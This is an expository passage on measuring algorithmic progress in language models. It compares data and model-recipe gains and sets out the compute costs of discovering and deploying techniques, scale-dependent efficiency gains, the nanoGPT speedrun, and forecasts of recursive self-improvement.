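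Older datasets differ much less from one another. Gundlach and colleagues conclude from the same experiments that most historical web datasets are within a factor of 3 in efficiency. The scores of 7-billion-parameter models trained on four older datasets support this, ranging only from 34.2 to 36.9. That 2.7-point range is smaller than the 4.8 points the new dataset gained when Li and colleagues doubled the training text. A developer would therefore have gained little by choosing among existing datasets, and the larger gain required a new filter.

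### Data or model recipe

In August 2025 Millidge, an AI researcher, argued that much of what people call algorithmic progress is data progress. He pointed out that Qwen3, from 2025, has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Llama 2, from 2023, but performs far better. He attributed most of the difference to datasets that are larger and much closer to the tasks people test, and compared this to a pupil whose whole education prepares them for one exam. He also noted that two data-labelling companies each earned roughly $1 billion in revenue, mostly, as far as he could tell, from large AI labs.

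Millidge based this view largely on experience. He proposed testing it by training old and new model recipes on old and new data with the same compute, to see which change mattered more. He expected the change in data to matter far more.

In September 2026 Patel and Han published an experiment very much like this. For each year from 2019 to 2025 they chose a public model recipe and a public text collection. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and include the optimiser, learning-rate schedule and network details. The collections run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which relies on a trained filter. They combined the seven recipes with the seven collections, trained models from scratch on budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, and searched for the best model size for each combination. They measured performance with OLMES, an average of ten fairly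 easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain at 10^19 FLOP | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Better model recipe | 3.7 times | 1.24 times |
| Better data | 12.0 times | 1.51 times |
| Both, measured together | about 15 times (from the yearly rate) | 1.57 times |

The data gain of 12.0 is 3.24 times the recipe gain of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, where gains add up, data accounts for about 65% of the sum of the two separate gains, rather than of the combined gain, and the recipe accounts for 35%. Patel and Han describe the two effects as mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. But the effects are much less independent in compute than they look in benchmark points. If they were independent in compute, making both changes would give a gain of 44 (12.0 times 3.7), about three times the actual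 gain.

Patel and Han give several reasons for caution. Their largest compute budget is about 30,000 times smaller than GPT-3's. Recipe improvements may matter more at larger scales, because many of them keep training stable or make it possible to use more chips. Data quality may matter less there, because a large model can learn from mediocre text and strict filtering leaves too little text to train on. Patel and Han carefully tuned only the learning rate, and they think the true uncertainty is larger than their error bars. Different recipes, data collections or benchmarks could also have changed the result. They did not test synthetic text or data written by experts, and they note that much of the progress of the past two years came from reinforcement learning.

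The experiment may also understate the value of newer collections because its small scale hides the advantage of their size. At 20 tokens per parameter, a budget of 10^19 FLOP needs only about 6 billion tokens, which OpenWebText can supply. Training a model on as much text as GPT-3 was trained on would require more than 30 passes through OpenWebText.

The result supports Millidge's prediction for small models, but critics have objected to his broader argument. One objection is that AI companies seem to spend much more on researchers and experimental compute than on human experts who write data. Another is that models keep improving in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity even though companies don't appear to hire many experts in those fields, which suggests that skills carry over from other training. Neither objection is very relevant to filtering web text, which needs few experts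 and was the main change that Patel and Han measured.

Critics also cited Gundlach and colleagues, who attribute most of the historical gain to changes in model design and scaling, and a fairly small remainder to data and everything else. But that analysis measures progress by loss, which barely reflects improvements in data. One of its co-authors replied that they do not claim data explains the remainder, and that their result is little evidence of what causes improvement on practical tasks. The two findings are compatible because they use different measures of progress.

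### Why data gains are hard to express in compute

Researchers can measure most pretraining improvements by comparing losses on the same unseen text, but this does not work when the training text changes. A model trained on code will predict code well and news articles badly, so the choice of test text favours whichever training set resembles it. Testing each model on unseen text from its own training collection doesn't work either, because simple, repetitive pages give a low loss. Their next word is easy to predict, even if a model learns little from them.

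Researchers therefore use benchmarks, as Li and colleagues and Patel and Han did. But developers can also choose training text that resembles a benchmark, and the Apple paper shows how strongly this affects scores. Its method ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and keeps the highest-ranked. Across more than 500 models trained with about 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP, existing filters needed 1.8 to 2.8 times as much compute to match its results. Compared with one unfiltered collection, the method reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.8 on Winogrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, and up to 10.4 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

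On 39 other benchmarks, the model trained on benchmark-like text lost its advantage, scoring 44.2 against 46.3 for a model trained with Li and colleagues' filter. The tradeoff was sharper when the researchers targeted a single benchmark. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on text chosen to resemble MMLU scored 53.0% on MMLU. A model with the same design and compute, trained on text chosen to resemble the word-prediction test LAMBADA, scored 26.2%, barely above guessing. On LAMBADA, the MMLU-targeted model scored 59.2% and the LAMBADA-targeted model 75.5%. Switching from one dataset to the other would have a CEG far above 1 on one test and below 1 on the other.

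This is different from leaked test questions. The Apple researchers got almost the same results after removing text that overlapped with the tests, and Li and colleagues found no drop in MMLU scores after doing the same. The models had learned the kind of task being tested. That may be what a developer wants, but the gain is much narrower than one from more compute.

Training on data that resembles the test can account for apparent progress between generations of models. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 base models with known training compute. At equal compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on the maths benchmark GSM8K than earlier ones. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data, about 30 million tokens for multiple-choice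 questions and 200 million for maths. The older models improved much more, and the difference between the generations fell to about half a point on each benchmark.

Question format seems to explain much of the difference on MMLU. On ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had no clear advantage when the test compared the probabilities they assigned to each answer. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format, the newer models were well ahead. Memorising the questions would not produce this pattern.

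Patel and Han's factor of 12 may include some of the same effect, since OLMES consists mostly of multiple-choice questions in English and newer filters often favour text that helps with such questions. Their finding that the Pile did worse than the older OpenWebText is some evidence for this, as they suggest that the scientific papers, code, legal opinions and patents added in the Pile help little with OLMES. Giving all the models the same practice before testing, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, would show how much of the gain remains once familiarity with the task is equal.

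## What counts as low cost

An innovation is low-cost if it takes only a small fraction of the compute used for the training run it improves. A better filter for web text meets this definition once it exists, but finding one that works takes many experiments. Whether an improvement counts as low-cost therefore depends on whether one includes the compute used to develop it, and on who supplies that compute.

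### Four kinds of cost

An improvement can cost compute or money in four ways:

- Applying it once. A developer who fine-tunes a model pays for the extra training a single time. A prompt needs no extra training.
- Running it. A technique that lengthens answers, or generates many and picks one, uses more compute on every question.
- Discovering it. Somebody has to pay researchers and run experiments, including those that fail.
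- Having the models it needs. Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model, and some methods also need a stronger model as a teacher.

Davidson and colleagues estimate the compute needed to apply and run each technique, but leave out discovery and human labour. The labour can cost more than the compute. Training a verifier with process supervision took about 0.001% of pretraining compute, but people first had to label 800,000 reasoning steps, which would take about 1,100 hours at five seconds per label. Data can also be expensive. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending on data, including reinforcement learning environments, in the billions of dollars.

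The CEG accounts for the pretrained model, since both models it compares had to be pretrained, but it leaves out any teacher model, as with Orca. A statement that fine-tuning takes 1% as much compute as pretraining describes the total only for someone who already has the pretrained model. Estimates of pretraining gains, such as those by Gundlach and colleagues or Patel and Han, compare training runs and leave out what it took to discover the improvements.

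### Applying and running the 2023 techniques

In the 2023 survey, fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of pretraining compute and sometimes less than 0.01%. Running costs varied much more.

| Technique | Fine-tuning, as a share of pretraining compute | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Process supervision | 0.001% | unchanged |
| WebGPT | 0.01% | unchanged |
| Self-generated coding puzzles | 0.04% | unchanged |
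| Verification | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Toolformer | 0.1% | unchanged |
| InstructGPT | 0.3% | unchanged |
| Orca | 2.5% | unchanged |
| Retrieval | below 3.3% | below 1.1 times |
| Minerva | 10% | unchanged |
| Chain-of-thought | none | up to 10 times |
| LATS | none | 80 times |
| Tree of Thoughts | none | about 100 times |

The figure for verification is 200 because the model writes 100 solutions and a verifier of the same size then reads each one. LATS tries five options at each of up to eight steps and calls the model twice per option, which makes up to 80 calls. "Unchanged" can be misleading because it depends on the baseline. For example, process supervision adds nothing to the compute needed to run the model only because the method it replaced also generated and scored many solutions.

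A small percentage of a large model's training compute can also be large in absolute terms. Google used about 710,000 chip-hours to fine-tune the largest Minerva, about a tenth of the 7.4 million it used to pretrain the underlying PaLM model. A tenth of that PaLM model's training compute is about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or roughly 80% of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives more recent figures. It reports the chip time for each stage of training Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the final post-training run of the reasoning version took about 9% as many GPU-hours as training the base model. The final run for the version that answers without long reasoning took 0.6%. Both figures leave out an earlier round of fine-tuning that the two versions share.

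### One demonstration or billions of answers

Suppose a compute-optimal model with 10^11 parameters took 10^25 FLOP to train, and a chain-of-thought prompt has a CEG of 9 but lengthens the model's answers from 100 tokens to 1,000. Getting the same improvement without the prompt would require training a model with 9 times the compute. Since the best model size grows roughly with the square root of compute, that model would have about 3 times as many parameters. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, compared with six for training.

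1. The larger model needs 9 × 10^25 − 10^25 = 8 × 10^25 FLOP more training.
2. An answer from the prompted model takes 2 × 10^11 × 1,000 = 2 × 10^14 FLOP.
3. An answer from the larger model takes 2 × (3 × 10^11) × 100 = 6 × 10^13 FLOP.
4. The prompted model therefore uses 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP more per answer. Dividing 8 × 10^25 by this gives about 5.7 × 10^11.

The prompt uses less total compute than the larger model until a service has given about 570 billion answers. Reaching that number would take more than 1,500 years at a million answers a day, or about 19 months at a billion a day.

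For a single demonstration, the prompted answer takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP, about a fifth of a second on one Nvidia H800 chip at its peak rate, while the alternative is a training run that only a few companies can afford. Davidson and colleagues therefore argue that the one-time cost matters most when somebody wants to show that a model can do something, and the running cost matters most in large-scale deployment. Even a single success with a dangerous capability may concern a regulator, so a technique that is far too expensive for a commercial product can still matter.

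The break-even point of 570 billion is sensitive to the assumptions. If the smaller model already exists, the compute for training it has been used either way, and the break-even point rises to about 640 billion. The published Chinchilla formula gives a best size of about 1.2 × 10^11 parameters for 10^25 FLOP, close to the example, but the refitted formula gives about 3 × 10^11. Models of that larger size take three times as much compute to run, which lowers the break-even point to about 190 billion. If each operation also takes twice the chip time when a model is writing answers, as in the earlier estimate for reinforcement learning, the break-even point halves.

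The CEG matters even more. The second estimate for chain-of-thought gave a CEG of at most 2 on typical tasks. Matching a gain of 2 takes only 10^25 FLOP of extra training, so with the original model size, the larger model uses less total compute after about 58 billion answers.

Some techniques never reach a break-even point. If the prompt only tripled the length of answers, it would use the same compute per answer as the larger model and always less overall. Retrieval adds less than 10% to the compute needed to run a model, so wherever it gives a real gain, it takes less total compute than a larger model at any volume. Repeated sampling, by contrast, can require far more compute per problem. A small AlphaCode model beat a much larger one by writing a million candidates per problem, which took about 33 times as much compute per problem as the larger model used. If a program is 500 tokens long,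 the larger model takes less total compute after about 235,000 problems.

### What known innovations took to discover

The best data on discovery come from Barnett (2025), *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, which lists 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from earlier versions. Barnett chose innovations that developers had used rather than those that other papers cite most. For each one, he added up the compute for every model trained in the original paper, including models trained for ablations, which are experiments that remove or change one component to see what it contributed. Where possible, he also recorded the combined speed of the chips.

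Nine of the 36 improvements used almost no compute. Most of these are ways to do the same calculation faster or to spread it over more chips, so researchers could check the result without training a whole model, though they still needed the chips. ZeRO, which divides the data structures used to train a model among many processors, needed hardware about as fast as 50 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

Among the remaining innovations, the compute used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year (plausible range 1.9 to 3.4). Compute per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of the experiments roughly doubled each year.

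The original Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, was among the improvements that took the least compute to develop. All the experiments ran on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips and used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. A single H100 at its peak rate could do that much arithmetic in about 11 hours. The Chinchilla study, which trained more than 400 models, used 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP by Barnett's estimate, about 2,600 times as much. The Transformer machine would have needed almost 40 years to do it.

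Even that figure must leave out the test of the result, because training Chinchilla took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The search was still worthwhile. By the lower estimate in the previous section, better balance would have cut GPT-3's training compute 1.6-fold, saving about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. One training run of that size would therefore have saved at least as much compute as all 400 models used, and every later developer could use the finding without repeating the search.

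Barnett also asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under strict limits on compute. A limit equal to GPT-2's training compute would have allowed about half of them, and so would a limit of eight H100 chips. He concluded that such limits alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

This conclusion holds less well for recent innovations. Barnett dates eight of the innovations to 2024, and the one that used the least compute took 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP, more than GPT-2's training. None of the eight, as published, would have met the limit. One, which trains a model to predict several tokens at once, used more compute than GPT-3. If the trends continue, he expects the typical innovation in 2028 to need about 1,000 H100s, and one that requires training runs to need about 10^24 FLOP. That would still be 10 to 100 times less than a leading training run used in 2025.

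The figures are lower bounds on what researchers spent, since papers rarely report failed experiments and other teams often do the large-scale testing later. But researchers may have needed less than these figures, because someone with a small budget would have trained smaller models and stopped bad runs sooner.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that the most valuable innovations need a lot of compute to develop and validate. His example is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. Researchers tested it on small models in 2019, when memory was not a serious constraint, and its value became clear only as models grew. He also counts the Transformer among the innovations that need large scale, but it was developed on eight chips. Discovering the Transformer took little compute, but finding out how much it helped at larger scales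 took a lot. Josephson answers a similar objection by saying that "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, more than most outside researchers can get.

### How much goes to experiments

Company accounts and project logs are more complete than papers because they include unpublished work. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' spending on research and development compute with the estimated cost of training the models they released. Final training runs made up 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax.

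The OpenAI figure relies on reports of documents shown to investors, which included projections for the end of the year. According to Epoch AI, the reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which brings the total to $5 billion. The other two companies published their spending when they went public. For all three companies, the remainder includes experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. The remainder is also measured in money, and a dollar spent on experiments probably buys less arithmetic because chips sit idle between runs.

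Staff add to this cost, but in Epoch AI's breakdown, MiniMax and Z.ai each spent less than half as much on staff as on research compute. MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $48 million on all its staff in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute and $72 million on all its staff in the first half of that year.

Open projects allow a more direct count. Olmo 3 took 8.34 million GPU-hours, and Morrison and colleagues attribute 82% of them to development, including failed runs, up from about half for the institute's earlier models. Development's share was lowest for pretraining, at 68.5%, above 91% for every stage of post-training, and 97.5% for mid-training, which trains the model on carefully chosen text after the main pretraining run. For each GPU-hour of the final mid-training run, the team used 39 on experiments, mostly to find a good mixture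 of data. Fine-tuning and data selection take little compute to apply, but in this project they used the most development compute relative to their final runs.

Novelty also increases the compute a project needs. In *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) analysed the logs of Moshi, a speech model that the French laboratory Kyutai built from scratch. The whole project took about 6.5 times the compute of the final run for Moshi's fairly standard language model, and around 40 times for the main speech model, which had few precedents. The researchers classed 1,472 runs as failures, but most were short, and failures and debugging together used only about 14% of the compute.

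Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* reports that the SmolLM3 team started from a recipe that had worked for a smaller model. The team used 161,280 GPU-hours on ablations and debugging, compared with 276,480 on the main pretraining run.

| Project or company | Final runs as a share of the total | Measured in |
|---|---|---|
| Moshi | below 4% | GPU-hours |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% | spending |
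| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 12.3% | spending |
| Olmo 3 | 18% | GPU-hours |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | 22.6% | spending |
| SmolLM3, pretraining only | 63% | GPU-hours |

Answering even a single question about model design can be expensive. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) trained 26 models to study how design choices affect a model's ability to handle long texts. This took about 170,000 H100-hours, slightly more than all of SmolLM3's ablations and debugging. At the $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, that is roughly $250,000 to $500,000, not counting initial experiments.

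Compute spending at the largest companies is growing quickly. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. According to Epoch AI, the company has committed about $50 billion to compute for all purposes in 2026. There is no public figure for the share that goes to experiments.

A competitor can avoid most of these costs. Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the leaders can learn what works from publications, rumours or the leading models' own answers, and skip much of the search. Final training runs should therefore take up a larger share of its compute. MiniMax fits this prediction, although its share falls to about 12% without its video models, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few, and the margins of error too wide, to estimate how much copying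 saves.

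## How gains change with scale, baseline and combination

A company that copies a competitor's method may gain much more or much less from it than the competitor did. The gain can depend on how much compute the company trains with, which older method it would otherwise use, and which other improvements it already has. A published CEG holds for one combination of these three factors.

### Parallel lines and diverging lines

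The part of the loss that training can remove usually follows a power law:

L − E = a × C^(−α)

On logarithmic scales this is a straight line. The coefficient a sets its height and the exponent α its slope. Suppose an old method has a₁ and α₁, and a new one has a₂ and α₂. For a new-method model trained with compute C, the gain, measured as compute added, is then:

f(C) = (a₁/a₂)^(1/α₁) × C^(α₂/α₁ − 1)

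If the slopes are equal, the exponent of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new line is steeper, the gain grows with compute. For example, if the scaling exponent rises from 0.05 to 0.06, f grows as C^0.2, so a gain of 2 at 10^20 FLOP becomes 20 at 10^25 FLOP.

Gains can also shrink as compute grows. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, mentions a paper which found that filtering web text helps less with more compute, until it is best not to filter at all. The gain from switching from Kaplan's to Chinchilla's balance of model size and training text first falls with compute and then rises.

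### LSTMs against Transformers

Gundlach and colleagues measured f(C) for the largest design change in recent language modelling, the move from LSTMs to Transformers. The LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design before 2017, reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. A Transformer instead looks directly back at the earlier tokens.

They trained Transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with about 1.6 to 20.5 million, all on the same web text. For each design, they tested eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes in short trial runs, then fitted a rule for choosing the rate at any size. They also trained a "retro" Transformer that reverses four later changes: the activation function (a formula applied to signals in the network), how the model encodes word positions, how it rescales its internal signals, and the learning-rate schedule.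 The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips.

| Design | Exponent α | Removable loss eliminated by ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 19.3% |
| Retro Transformer | 0.089 | 18.5% |
| LSTM | 0.067 | 14.3% |

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Gundlach and colleagues put the gap at a factor of about 77 at the compute levels of 2017.

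The retro and modern Transformers have nearly the same slope, and so do Transformers trained with an old and a new optimiser. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat these changes as worth a constant multiple of compute. That is a reasonable approximation, but if the small difference in slope (0.089 versus 0.093) is real and persists, the gain from the four changes roughly doubles between 10^15 and 10^22 FLOP.

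When slopes differ, the size of a gain also depends heavily on whether it is measured as compute added or compute saved. Gundlach and colleagues use a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP for 2023. By their rounded coefficients, an LSTM would need roughly 1,400 times that budget to match a retro Transformer trained with it (compute added). A retro Transformer could match an LSTM trained with that budget using about 230 times less compute (compute saved). Gundlach and colleagues formally define the gain as compute saved, but their published figure for this step, 1,309, agrees with compute added.

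### How far the lines can be trusted

The main weakness of these estimates is their reliance on extrapolation. By the usual approximation, the largest of these models took between 1 × 10^17 and 2 × 10^17 FLOP to train, so the 2023 figures extend the fitted lines about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Even the gap of 29 seems to involve some extrapolation, because the LSTM line reaches a loss of 4.4 only at several times the compute of the largest LSTM.

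Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the losses at 10^16 FLOP as measured. Their estimate of total progress by 2023, normally 3,360, then ranges from 485 to 35,860. (They also report a range of 17 to 2.16 million, but it comes from a calculation that changes the predicted losses at scales where they had real measurements.)

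A 25% change in the difference between the exponents is only 0.0065. The statistical error on each exponent is at most 0.001, but the choice of training settings could easily have a larger effect. A separate study of Transformers, which Gundlach and colleagues cite in support of their own result, found exponents from 0.092 to 0.106.

The LSTM line is the less certain of the two. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. When they checked some of the obvious choices, turning off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, lowered the best loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9, and a single layer did better than two. They still think a thorough search for better settings at every size could improve how LSTMs scale. The older optimiser, SGD, is a precedent.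 Researchers long thought it was inherently worse for Transformers, until a later study found settings that nearly closed the gap.

Other evidence is mixed. A 2021 study of speech models also found that Transformers scale more steeply than LSTMs, but two other studies found that changes in design or optimiser barely affected the slope. It seems fairly safe to say that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute over the range tested, but its size at 10^22 FLOP is much less certain.

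All of this concerns pretraining loss. Nobody has published a comparable function for reinforcement learning on checkable problems. Forethought suspects that the gains from reinforcement learning also grow with scale, partly because a model must solve some problems before it can learn from its successes, but it describes the evidence as inconclusive.

### A test on two sizes of model

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, earlier divided innovations into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at all scales, and compute-dependent ones, which help little or even do harm at small scales but help a lot at large ones. One of the co-authors is Josephson, whose argument that the most valuable innovations need a lot of compute appeared in the last section.

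Their estimates from published results put the largest gains in the compute-dependent group, with 20 to 50 for the Transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts models. Two compute-independent changes, layer normalisation and rotary position encoding, have gains of about 1.7 each. Some of these comparisons are loose. The upper figure for the Transformer compares a single model with an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are combined. The upper figure for mixture-of-experts models is the chip-hours used for Llama 3.1 405B divided by those used for DeepSeek-V3, but these two models differ in many other ways and were trained on different chips.

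Sanderson and colleagues then ran their own tests on small GPT-style models of about 50 and 110 million parameters. They trained each version for 50,000 steps and compared how many steps each needed to reach the unmodified model's loss.

| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
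| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention, layer normalisation and rotary encoding together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sanderson and colleagues classed the first two as compute-dependent and the others as compute-independent. They see support for this in multi-query and sparse attention, which went from harmful to roughly neutral as the model grew.

The evidence is weak. Two sizes that differ by a factor of about two can't establish a trend, and the reported gains for both compute-dependent changes are below 1 at both sizes. The experiments did not include mixture-of-experts models or compare the Transformer with an older design, although these innovations have the largest estimated gains. Multi-query attention is a poor test case because it is meant to make a finished model faster to run and was not expected to lower the loss.

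Two other features of the results count against the classification. The gain from the supposedly compute-independent changes fell by almost half as scale increased, from 3.48 to 1.80. The figures for the compute-dependent changes are also inconsistent. At the larger size, the unmodified model reached a loss of 3.542, while the model with multi-query attention reached 3.535 and the one with sparse attention 3.418. Both modified models must therefore have passed 3.542 within the 50,000 steps, which means a gain of at least 1 by the paper's rule, but the reported gains are 0.93 and 0.96. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues cover more sizes and compare LSTMs directly with Transformers, so they are much better evidence that some gains grow with compute.

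### Why separate gains do not multiply

If efficiency gains multiply, a change that doubles efficiency and another that triples it will together give a sixfold gain. Gundlach and colleagues tested this with ablations, reverting one component at a time in a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measuring how much more compute the model then needed. Placing normalisation before each layer's calculation, rather than after it as in older designs, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. The factor was 1.44 for rotary position encoding and 1.17 for a newer activation function, while the choice of learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

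Multiplying the individual gains from the four changes that separate the retro Transformer from the modern one gives 3.55, but Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 1.33 when they reverted all four together. For the whole path from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, the product is 21.7 and the measured gain is 7.9. The step from the LSTM to the retro Transformer contributes a factor of about 6 to both figures, so nearly all of the shortfall comes from the four smaller changes.

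The size of the shortfall depends on the method. The 1.33 figure comes from the fitted scaling lines, whereas the individual ablations come from single training runs. If single runs are used throughout, the four changes together give 2.7, much closer to 3.55.

Gundlach and colleagues compare the effect to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would probably do worse there than in the original Model T, because the other parts no longer suit it. An ablation therefore measures the mismatch as well as the loss of the better part. Suppose two changes each give a gain of 1.2 alone and 3 together. Removing either one from the finished model cuts the gain by a factor of 2.5, and multiplying the two ablation results gives 6.25, about twice the true total. Adding each change separately to the old model and multiplying the gains gives 1.44, less than half the true total.

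Changes with overlapping effects create the opposite error. Suppose two changes each give a gain of 2 alone but only 2.5 together. Multiplying the gains measured by adding each change alone gives an estimate of 4, while multiplying those measured by removing each change from the pair gives about 1.6.

Interactions are sometimes small. Sanderson and colleagues added their changes to an unmodified model, and multiplying the separate gains from layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention predicts a total gain of 3.65 for the smaller model and 1.92 for the larger. These predictions are within about 7% of the measured totals, 3.48 and 1.80. A list of CEGs from different papers doesn't show whether the interactions are large or small, so multiplying them is safe only if someone has tested the combination.

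### The nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, avoids the multiplication problem by measuring each change against the current record. Competitors try to train a small language model, with 124 million parameters in the original version, to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, this took 45 minutes in early 2024, about 3 minutes by January 2025 and 2 minutes 20 seconds by autumn 2025.

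In October 2026, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) cut the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7. The method uses n-grams (runs of consecutive tokens) to retrieve hints that help the model predict the next token. This entry contributed a factor of 6 to the total speed-up since early 2024, which is now about 400-fold.

Progress before it was much more gradual. Over 25 consecutive earlier records listed by Brunborg, the time fell from 180.8 to 132.2 seconds. Each record saved a little over 1% on average, and the largest saving was 3.6%. Moving to a newer version of PyTorch, a standard programming library, saved 2.4%, four times as much as a new optimiser called NorMuon.

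Multiplying the savings in this list gives the correct total, because each is measured from where the previous one ended. But the credit each change gets depends on the order in which people found them. If two changes do the same job, the earlier one gets nearly all the credit. Small savings are also hard to distinguish from the effects of changes in measurement. Re-timing one record under a new timing rule and a newer library version raised it from 176 to 180.8 seconds, a bigger difference than 23 of the next 25 changes produced.

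The contest also measures time, so faster communication between chips improves the record even though it leaves the number of operations unchanged and has a CEG of 1. A separate track for optimisers counts training steps, so faster code doesn't improve the result. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 attempts at this track by 18 AI models working autonomously. The best, by Claude Fable 5, needed 2,726 steps. The published percentages imply a starting point of about 3,290 steps and a human record of about 2,600, so the model closed 82% of the gap between them.

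Above all, the speedrun gives f(C) at only one point. Some of its methods have proved useful at far larger scales, including the optimiser Muon, which the developers of Kimi K2 adopted, but others may not work as well there. For example, Brunborg's hints could help a large model much less, because it has probably already learned most common runs of words. A contest with a single small target can't test this. The list also leaves out the ideas that failed.

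### One series of models, two rates of progress

Gundlach and colleagues use mixture-of-experts models to illustrate how much the baseline matters. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so a mixture-of-experts model can have far more parameters without needing more arithmetic per token.

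Suppose a developer trains a larger mixture-of-experts Transformer every year without changing the method. If its compute grows about 4.1-fold a year, as the compute of notable models has, its algorithmic efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM widens with compute. Its efficiency does not grow relative to dense Transformers, because Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture-of-experts gives a constant twofold gain.

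The 63% growth is real, and a developer still using LSTMs would fall further behind every year. But the growth comes entirely from larger training runs, and a developer who already uses Transformers could not expect to gain nearly as much from new ideas.

The assumed constant of 2 is doubtful. Forethought cites one paper that estimates a gain of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimates 20 at 10^20. Their estimates differ, but in both papers the gain rises with compute. A reply to MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* describes an experiment in which using one eighth of the experts gave a gain of about 3 and using one thirty-second gave about 6. The models needed 3 and 6 times as much text for each parameter in use to get these gains. The commenter argues that comparing both designs at the same ratio of text to parameters makes mixture-of-experts look worse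 than it is. If the gain grows with compute, the same series of models would show some progress even against dense Transformers.

### Forecasts of self-accelerating research

Some researchers expect AI systems to take over AI research and improve their own algorithms faster and faster without new chips, a scenario known as a software intelligence explosion. The case for this scenario depends heavily on how quickly algorithms have improved in the past.

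In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe how better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further improvements, which may also become harder to find. Progress accelerates by itself only if a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1%, with human labour and compute held fixed. In their rough calibration, this requires each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capability index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual effect is about 9% and rising. They list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside AI companies among the biggest unknowns, and note that past progress depended on growing compute.

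Many forecasts summarise the question in a single number, r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. If much of the measured efficiency growth came from applying old ideas at larger scales, the estimate of r is too high for a world in which compute stays fixed.

Davidson, who also led the 2023 survey of post-training gains, accepts this objection in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) but thinks the correction is small. The argument uses a hypothetical company that trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and then, using better algorithms, trains its best model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026.

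1. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 algorithms would take 10^26 FLOP. Dividing by 3 × 10^25 gives a gain of about 3.
2. The company then trains a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10^25 FLOP. Matching that model with the 2025 algorithms would take 2.5 × 10^25, a gain of 2.5.

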